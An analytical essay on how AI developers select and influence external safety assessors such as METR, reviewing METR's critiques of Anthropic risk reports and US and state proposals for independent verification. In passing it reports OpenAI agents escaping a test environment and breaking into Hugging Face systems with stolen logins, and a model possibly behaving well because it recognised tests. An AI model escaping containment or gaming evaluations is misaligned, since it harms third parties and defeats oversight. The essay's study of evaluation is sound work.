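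Rating agencies had thousands of issuers to serve, while frontier AI has a handful of developers. In the earlier example with K clients, having so few pushes assessors towards leniency, because an assessor with five clients who all hear about a harsh verdict is no safer than an assessor with one. But assessors are also scarce, which protects them. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and outsiders trust even fewer. A developer that dropped METR after a critical report would face awkward questions and might not find a credible replacement. A bank could take a CDO from one rating agency to another without this trouble, because the first agency's opinion stayed secret.

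Assessors that take no fee are rewarded with access instead. Access is probably a weaker incentive to be lenient than money for an assessor with other funds, such as METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But access is harder to replace. A common fund could pay an assessor's staff, as the pool in Gujarat paid the pollution auditors, whereas only Anthropic can give an assessor access to Anthropic. Some assessors need access less than others. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence.

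AI assessors also mostly write prose, while a rating agency gives a grade and a domain-name panel orders a transfer or refuses it. Prose removes one strong motive for leniency, since no single grade decides whether the client makes millions, but it also makes leniency harder to detect. Researchers detected a problem in Gujarat partly because so many readings fell just inside the legal limit, and an assessor who writes "low" instead of "moderate" leaves no such pattern. Ajeya Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Honest experts can therefore disagree widely, and that is when a developer gains most from shopping for an assessor.

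Later events seldom expose a lenient AI assessor the way defaults expose a lax rating agency, but some incidents let outsiders compare what a developer and its assessors had said with what happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and then used stolen logins to break into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few such incidents would still be far too little evidence to grade an assessor on.

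AI assessments also lack an opposing party. In a domain-name dispute, the registrant can file a response and ask for a larger panel, though most don't. The people an unsafe model might hurt can't do either in an AI assessment, while the developer usually reads the draft and comments on it. Better contracts between developer and assessor won't easily fix this, because the people at risk don't sign them. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work, which would bring in an organisation that has suffered from misbehaving agents, although those agents were OpenAI's and Hugging Face would be assessing Anthropic.

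Many AI assessors have a reason to be strict that bond analysts lacked. They took up this work because they think AI is dangerous, and some of their donors think so too. An assessor who starts out too alarmed and then softens to please a developer might end up about right, so even proof that developers influence assessors would not prove that the verdicts are too favourable.

### Five reviews in thirteen months

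Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR published five reviews of parts of those reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), warned that METR's practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

The second review, in March 2026, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it thought several supporting claims were weak, and it worried that the model had behaved well in tests because it could tell they were tests. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

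The May review was harsher. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey, which METR considered nearly worthless as evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

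The October review was lighter and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The last review contains the best evidence against leniency. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators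 in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An assessor that wanted to please Anthropic could have left the public wording alone, and outsiders would not have known that the private version was less certain.

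### How unwelcome was the acceleration finding?

METR published its larger study of acceleration at Anthropic on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

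METR had a lot of discretion over that headline and could truthfully have led with 1.4. Its main estimate from a benchmark index was 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gave 1.4.

It is less clear that Anthropic would have preferred 1.4. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up AI research, so a high figure supported his case. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would take fast progress as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the result consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The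 study is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than the review of the August report, in which METR found fault with something Anthropic had told the public.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's review. Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed", whereas the review called this plausible. The review was about models from July, while Cotra was drawing on the newer study, so the two statements don't conflict, and the difference need not reflect institutional caution.

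In March, May and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or wording but still agreed that the risk was low. An honest assessor would do this if the models were not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, which seems likely. But an assessor hoping to be invited back might also criticise the argument while going easy on the conclusion. The May review gives readers some protection against such leniency, because METR named the outside evidence that had changed its mind.

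METR's criticism did not soften over the series, and the November review was in one respect the most serious. But Anthropic's models were also becoming more capable, and an assessor whose standards were slowly slipping could still sound more worried each time if the risks were growing faster.

### Did critical findings cost METR anything?

So far METR seems to have kept its access. Five months after METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, Anthropic gave it something close to an employee's access. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR published a detailed report in late August, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident in September. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and found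 several new ones. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor.

The chance of losing a client after an honest bad verdict (q in the earlier example) looks low for METR but may be higher for other assessors. A developer would probably find METR the hardest assessor to drop quietly, and might never contact a smaller organisation again after it reported the same findings.

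### Evidence that only the assessor has seen

Anthropic's redactions to the November study do not suggest that METR was lenient. If anything, they hid the stronger part of METR's case. Mowshowitz points out that the public report relies on benchmark estimates because those were what METR could publish, and that METR implies it had better evidence. One redaction removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

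That last point is a reason to want a second opinion, but Anthropic has declined to allow one. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the redacted information because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company continues to assess the trade-off.

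The commercial reason is believable, since a rival would want to know what speeds up Anthropic's research. But it is a better argument against publishing the material than against letting a few people read it in confidence, which the letter does not offer. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material.

Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion depends on facts that the assessor saw and the reader did not. He doesn't mean it as an insult, because such a report may be the only way to learn anything about a company's secrets. Cotra prefers to publish as much evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the assessors too. She argues that this would make it much harder for AI companies "to get away with engaging overly-friendly evaluators". Six weeks after she wrote that, her organisation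 had to publish its most important study without most of its best evidence.

Developers can also influence the wording of an assessor's summary. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Readers can't see what Anthropic changed, if anything.

METR handled the March and May reviews better. Anthropic revised its reports after METR saw them, so METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews and listed the differences. It also told readers to rely on its review of the original. If an assessor published only its review of the revised report, a developer could wait for the criticism, fix its report and get a milder review, and readers would not learn how good the original was.

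### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, 2026) reported both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had done.

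The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but had given him no details. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

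Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been right to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing the rule and what he shared.

The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Assessors depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees become afraid to talk, an assessor will hear about fewer problems and write a more favourable report, even if its standards are as strict as before. There is no public evidence yet on whether OpenAI's staff now tell METR less.

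### Short visits and quiet exits

Some assessments have been too brief or too narrow for the assessor to check much. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model. METR called its assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR had time to run a few tests but could hardly have checked 212 scores. Even in the eleven-week study, according to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

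Refusals and departures are harder to see because neither side has to announce that a developer turned an assessor away or let a contract lapse. METR acknowledged that its working relationships with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shaped the terms of its early 2026 pilot study of the four companies. A company could leave silently, and METR set a high bar for contesting redactions. METR may have needed those terms to get four competitors to take part. But a silent exit, like an unpublished credit rating, is hidden from the public, so a list of participants can leave out companies that were asked to take part but didn't stay.

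Buck describes a related dilemma about how to assess developers that refuse access. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer with unusually bad practices benefits from hiding them. If the assessor assumes the worst, the developer can say the assessor doesn't know what it is talking about. The second problem arose when AI Lab Watch, a site that scored AI companies on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the scores less credible as a result.

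### Who counts as independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, has tried to set rules for independence. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for assessors, signed its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

The letter sets out five conditions. Assessors should have full editorial control, should not be owned by AI companies or do other significant business with them, and should not accept payment that depends on what they find. Each company should admit several organisations and let them disagree in public. Assessors should be open about their methods and terms, and companies should be able to redact only within a limited time and for a few permitted reasons. Companies should not retaliate against assessors for unflattering findings. An assessor should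 get the same access as the company's highly privileged staff, including candid private conversations with employees.

None of the five conditions concerns who chooses the assessor. The one about retaliation comes closest, but it mentions protection only from lawsuits and loss of funding. A developer could provide both protections and still not invite a critical assessor back. The letter also calls for candid conversations with staff, but not for companies to protect the employees who have them. That gap looked more serious three weeks later, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak.

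The Forum had already written a longer standard, AEF-1, which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for assessors. It requires that the developer had no "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the assessor disclosed potential conflicts of interest. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The Forum cites early use of the standard by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

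Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the Forum's members aren't independent in any sense the public would accept. He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund assessors, and that staff move between the companies, charities and assessors. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman examines. Bak-Coleman's test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He compares the situation to oil companies whose investors fund the groups that check on them.

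He shows that the ties exist but not that they changed any report. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. A donor might prefer a favourable assessment because they own shares in an AI company, or an alarming one because they fear an AI catastrophe, and the same donor could have both motives. These ties would remain even if a lottery picked the assessors, so they are a separate problem from selection.

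People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1, with examples.

Two of Bak-Coleman's examples concern employment. The checklist covers current jobs but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, whereas the journal PNAS requires its authors to cover the previous 48 months. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. This was a conflict of interest that gave the assessor a reason to be lenient. However, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure, which gave readers more information than the question required. He also notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then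 contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist does not show this.

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026 also counts against the theory that developers pick friendly assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have a motive to be hard on OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the assessment.

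His point about future access matters most here. He invents an assessor named Andy, who worries that without a glowing report he will never be "invited back for subsequent evaluations". He argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this. Disclosure certainly can't, because every assessor that a developer has chosen and might choose again would disclose the same conflict, and readers would be no better able to tell which of them had given in to it.

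Bak-Coleman expects his critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure and the public's perception of it matter more than what any individual has done. That is a fair argument about whether people will trust assessors, but a weaker one about whether the assessments are right. His second article appeared on 3 December, so the Forum has had little time to respond to the details.

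### Why there is no drift rate yet

Drift is a change over time in how favourably an assessor judges evidence of the same strength. To measure it, a researcher would have to separate it from changes in the models and in which assessments get published. Public reports on AI don't allow this, because most of them don't give verdicts on a common scale and nobody knows how dangerous the models were.

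It is hard to tell from METR's past work whether working with developers makes it more lenient, because its reports with and without developer involvement cover different kinds of models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Even if METR had judged the 12 more kindly, the difference could come from the models. METR does sometimes test models after release without the developer's involvement, and doing this regularly for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would make the comparison much fairer.

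There are also too few assessments to tell whether assessors are becoming lenient. Suppose a strict assessor would agree with a developer's main conclusion in 70% of reviews and a lenient one in 90%. The strict assessor would agree five times out of five with probability 0.17 and the lenient one with probability 0.59, so five agreements in a row would be only about 3.5 times as likely from the lenient assessor. A researcher would need about 62 reviews from before a shift from 70% to 90% and 62 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

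The first step would be to build a register of every engagement, including unpublished assessments, assessments that either side broke off, and requests that a developer refused. It should also record the assessor's conclusion as it stood before the developer commented. Assessors' own lists can't replace this register because they can be incomplete. For instance, METR's list of evaluations omits its work on Mythos 5.1, which it published separately.

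The best evidence would come from having two assessors evaluate the same model with the same files, one chosen by the developer and the other by lottery. Differences between their reports could not then be due to differences between models. OpenAI's four embedded assessors won't provide this evidence, because the company has agreed different work with each. A study using pass-or-fail verdicts would still need many models. If 25% of models passed only with the developer's assessor and 5% passed only with the randomly chosen one, it would take about 50 models to detect the difference reliably. A study using detailed scores would need fewer.

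A cheaper method would be to remove the original verdict and the assessor's name from old evidence, then ask a new team what they would conclude from it. If the original assessor's verdicts had become steadily more lenient than the new team's, that would be drift. The team would need to see the redacted evidence, so developers would have to agree to share it or a government would have to require them to.

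Developers may resist any of this. Buck describes METR's pilot study as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies, and he thinks easy comparisons give developers more reason not to share information. Data that would reveal leniency might therefore lead developers to show assessors less.

Comparing a developer's verdicts before and after a change of assessor could also help show whether assessors become lenient. A developer that replaces a strict assessor with a friendly one will get better verdicts even if neither has become more lenient, so the useful cases are those in which the assessor's fixed term ended or it left for its own reasons. The embedded arrangements are too new to have produced any such cases. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which would at least show whether OpenAI invites Transluce back after reading what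 Transluce wrote.

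## Which AI proposals would change who chooses the assessor?

Most of the rules American lawmakers wrote in 2026 would regulate AI assessors more closely but let developers keep choosing them. The clearest exception is a plan from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, for a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors. Some writers would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk judges their safety. Others would have the government test the models itself.

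Several of these schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. The idea draws on "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023. In their proposal, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete over how to reach them.

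| Proposal | Who selects | Who pays | Who re-checks | Assessor's liability | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | No rule | Ordinary law | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Officials may order another assessment | Immune except for willful misconduct | Summary and redacted report |
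| California's SB 813 | Whoever commissions the audit | The assessed company may, whatever the result | No rule | Ordinary law | Nothing required on individual audits |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | An institute evaluates the whole pilot | Unclear | Unclear |
| FAS clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Government oversees the auditors | Unclear | Unclear |
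| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, which the developer probably picks | Developer, through premiums | Unclear | Insurer pays for harm, up to a limit | Unclear |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayer | Unclear | Unclear | Varies |

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to the developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed of these proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

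The bill sets two main tiers of company. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A company could easily pass this audit by following a weak framework. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

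Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out a gap in the second tier. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so escape the IVO requirement. He would apply the requirement to any company that meets either threshold.

When an IVO does the assessment, the bill would take away or restrict three of the five powers that developers now hold over their assessments. The bill sets the scope, which includes models that a company uses only internally. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on what it saw. The developer could redact the public version only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and national security. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security,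 could read the full report and rule on whether a redaction was justified. No official could do either when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence in November.

The developer would still choose the IVO and presumably pay it. The bill doesn't require anyone to assign IVOs to developers or to rotate them, and it doesn't limit how long an IVO may serve the same developer. A developer that drops a strict IVO wouldn't have to explain why.

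The ban on fees that depend on the result covers the compliance audit, but the section on IVOs has no such ban. The omission is odd, because an IVO has far more room to be lenient than an auditor checking whether a company followed its own rules. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could easily include the ban in them. But a flat fee would not be enough to prevent leniency, as New York's garages showed.

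The same rules might extend to compulsory rotation. Assigning IVOs to developers would be harder to reconcile with a law that requires the developer to "retain" one. An optional power to assign them may also not achieve much, since the SEC never used its discretion to have someone else assign rating agencies.

An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

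Simultaneous delivery would stop a developer from withholding a bad report, which would remove one of the main ways to shop for a favorable assessment. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, and it doesn't cover informal conversations before the developer hires an IVO. A developer could ask several IVOs what they think of its safeguards and hire the least concerned, much as bond issuers used preliminary ratings to choose a rating agency.

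The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party auditing and verification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause would presumably also stop states from making developers accept an assigned assessor, so no state could try compulsory assignment before Congress decided on it for the country.

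In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then add rules on who chooses the assessor.

### Second opinions and lost licences

The part of the FRONTIER Act most like Gujarat's back-checks is a clause on "ad hoc assessments". It would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, check whether a developer had fixed a problem, or follow up an incident.

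The clause allows this in two ways. The Under Secretary may require the developer "to obtain" an assessment, in which case the developer seems free to choose the assessor again. Or the Under Secretary may require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, which would let an official choose the assessor. Neither version requires the second IVO to be different from the first. The bill also sets no minimum number of re-checks and doesn't specify who pays for them. If officials order re-checks only after an accident, a lenient IVO faces little risk in a year without one.

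Congress could fix much of this with a small amendment requiring a second IVO, drawn by lot, to repeat one in five assessments, chosen at random. An IVO that reported every six months would have a 59% chance of facing at least one re-check within two years. With five developers in the top tier, the re-checks would add only about two assessments a year.

The bill's main threat to a lenient IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revoking an IVO's licence if models it has verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This matches the penalty in the earlier example with K clients where an assessor, once exposed, loses all its business at once.

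But someone has to discover the failure, and the bill's standard makes that hard. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about both. Without an accident or a second assessment, the Under Secretary would struggle to prove that an IVO had been wrong to approve a model.

An IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to act. It might therefore protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, without becoming more accurate. Corporate bond ratings similarly became stricter but no more accurate after the Dodd-Frank Act. A report with a hundred recommendations could also make the three serious ones easy to miss.

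Revocation would be hardest to use while there are few IVOs. The duty to retain one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on work. If only two are in business, revoking one licence could leave some developers unable to comply, so the Under Secretary might well hesitate. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry.

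### Who can sue the assessor?

People harmed by a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO that had approved the model. A licensed IVO would be immune unless its "willful misconduct" caused death or serious physical injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct. If an IVO deliberately passed a model that then caused $10 billion of property damage but injured nobody, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

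The bill forbids IVOs from making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for it. A developer that misleads the government in its own follow-up report faces up to $1 million per day.

There is a reasonable case for immunity. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Few assessors could pay for harm on that scale, so the right to sue them would do little for victims and might scare off careful organisations with something to lose. But immunity would also protect a careless IVO, which makes the licence and the re-checks more important. A cap on damages, set at a few years of the IVO's fees, would keep some financial penalty without bankrupting an assessor for one honest mistake.

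In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An IVO that arrives after a decision depends on what the developer wrote down, regardless of who chose the IVO.

### California, Connecticut and the European Union

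California has a law on IVOs, though some commentators think the bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as enacted. The law is much weaker than the original bill. The 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

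The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require any company to hire an IVO. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but it must not depend on that company operationally. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to disclose its verdicts.

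A developer could therefore commission three audits and publish the best one. In the earlier example of shopping among honest assessors, this raised an unsafe system's chance of a pass from 20% to almost 49%. The developer would gain less from this than under the original bill, because an audit is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A plaintiff's lawyers might also uncover the unpublished audits, but the public would have no way to do so.

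A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither measure appears to take the choice of auditor away from the company. BSA, which represents software companies, objected to SB 813 on the ground that California might diverge from international standards. If each state kept its own list of approved assessors, smaller organisations might not be able to afford to qualify for all of them.

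Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) created a pilot programme under which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must evaluate the programme and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026, bill analysis). *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that certification would help companies in court without fully shielding them, and that developers would typically select and pay the certifiers.

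A cap of five IVOs doesn't prevent shopping, since a developer needs only two to pick the more lenient one. But the pilot could produce data that AI assessment lacks. If the institute recorded every verdict, including unpublished ones, and which companies changed IVO and why, it could start to see whether strict IVOs lose clients.

A bill in Ohio would go further than either law. Courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to verification by a licensed IVO, and a plaintiff would have to rebut that presumption. This benefit would persuade more developers to take part, but it would also make a favourable verdict more valuable, as bank and insurance rules did for bond ratings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites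 a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of how companies evaluate their models, according to Fortune (2026). But under its Code of Practice, which shows developers how to comply, those whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing. Free access lowers an assessor's costs but does not determine who the assessor should be. Article 92 matters more for selection because it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could use this power to check the verdict of an assessor the developer chose.

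### The case for letting developers choose

Hadfield and Freedman, who support IVOs, argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that AI companies hold much of the technical knowledge regulators need, and that development cycles now last weeks or months while regulation takes years. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the IVO legislation. Hadfield and Freedman want the government to decide which outcomes it wants on matters such as biological risk or child safety. Several IVOs would compete for licences to verify each outcome, and would design and run the tests themselves.

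They do not want the industry to regulate itself, and they accept that only a government can set binding baselines, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the aim as making the builder, the tester and the standard-setter three separate entities. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial reason to favour the developers.

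King adds that competition would reward good work. Former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from government safety institutes could set up IVOs, and each IVO would build a track record. He writes that no developer wants an IVO that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence.

Expertise is a good reason to use private assessors, but it doesn't show that the developer should pick among them, because a neutral body could assign the same engineers from the same licensed IVOs. Competition is the better argument for developer choice, because a developer will notice a slow or clumsy assessor sooner than an official would. But a developer also has a reason to leave a strict IVO. King's list of what developers want from an IVO does not include strictness, so all the pressure to be strict would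 have to come from the licence.

Hadfield and Freedman cite ICANN as a success of private governance in technical coordination, but its record on arbitration is less encouraging. ICANN approved the arbitration providers, much as a government would license IVOs, but let complainants choose among them. The strictest provider soon closed, perhaps partly for that reason.

Supporters could also argue that employees might be more guarded with an assessor the government had imposed on them. An embedded assessor learns a lot from employees who talk to it freely, and METR got its unusually wide access at Anthropic by invitation. A law that compels a company to hand over documents can't make employees volunteer what the documents leave out. Nobody has tested whether imposing an AI assessor makes staff more guarded, but bank regulators rely on examiners who face the same difficulty.

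Competition and assignment can also be combined. IVOs could compete for licences by proposing better methods, as Hadfield and Freedman want, and a lottery could then assign the cases, with better odds for IVOs whose past findings had held up when re-checked. IVOs would still have an incentive to improve, but the developer would not decide which ones had improved.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

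*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them to audits. An opt-in industry fee would pay for the system, and the government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

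The memo supports its plan by comparing AI with cars, toys, aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where outsiders check what the maker says. The comparison with company accounts partly weakens its case, because although American companies' auditors are accredited and work under government oversight, the companies still choose them, which is the arrangement the plan is meant to avoid for AI.

The opt-in fee is the plan's weakest part, because a developer that expects a harsh verdict can stay out, and those that take part can threaten to leave. The clearinghouse might then go easy on developers as a group, even if no auditor had a reason to favour a particular one. Many plants in Gujarat filed no audits even though audits were compulsory there. Congress could make the fee compulsory or limit government contracts to developers that take part.

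Assignment also has to work with very few assessors, since only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth and some specialise in one kind of risk. If only one can assess a model's biological risks, the clearinghouse has nobody else to assign, but competition between IVOs can't work then either. Who picks the assessor matters once there are two qualified ones with different standards.

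Assessors are scarce partly because they lack funding. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would support assessors with good internal security and a record in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and would let small assessors grow without depending on a single developer. It could operate years before Congress created a clearinghouse, but on its own it would not change who chooses the assessor.

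Security is a more serious objection, because assigned auditors whom the developer had not vetted would see secrets worth billions of dollars, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands. Accreditation could require background checks and secure facilities. The developer could also have a limited right to object to an assigned auditor, similar to the strikes Klerman proposed for domain-name providers.

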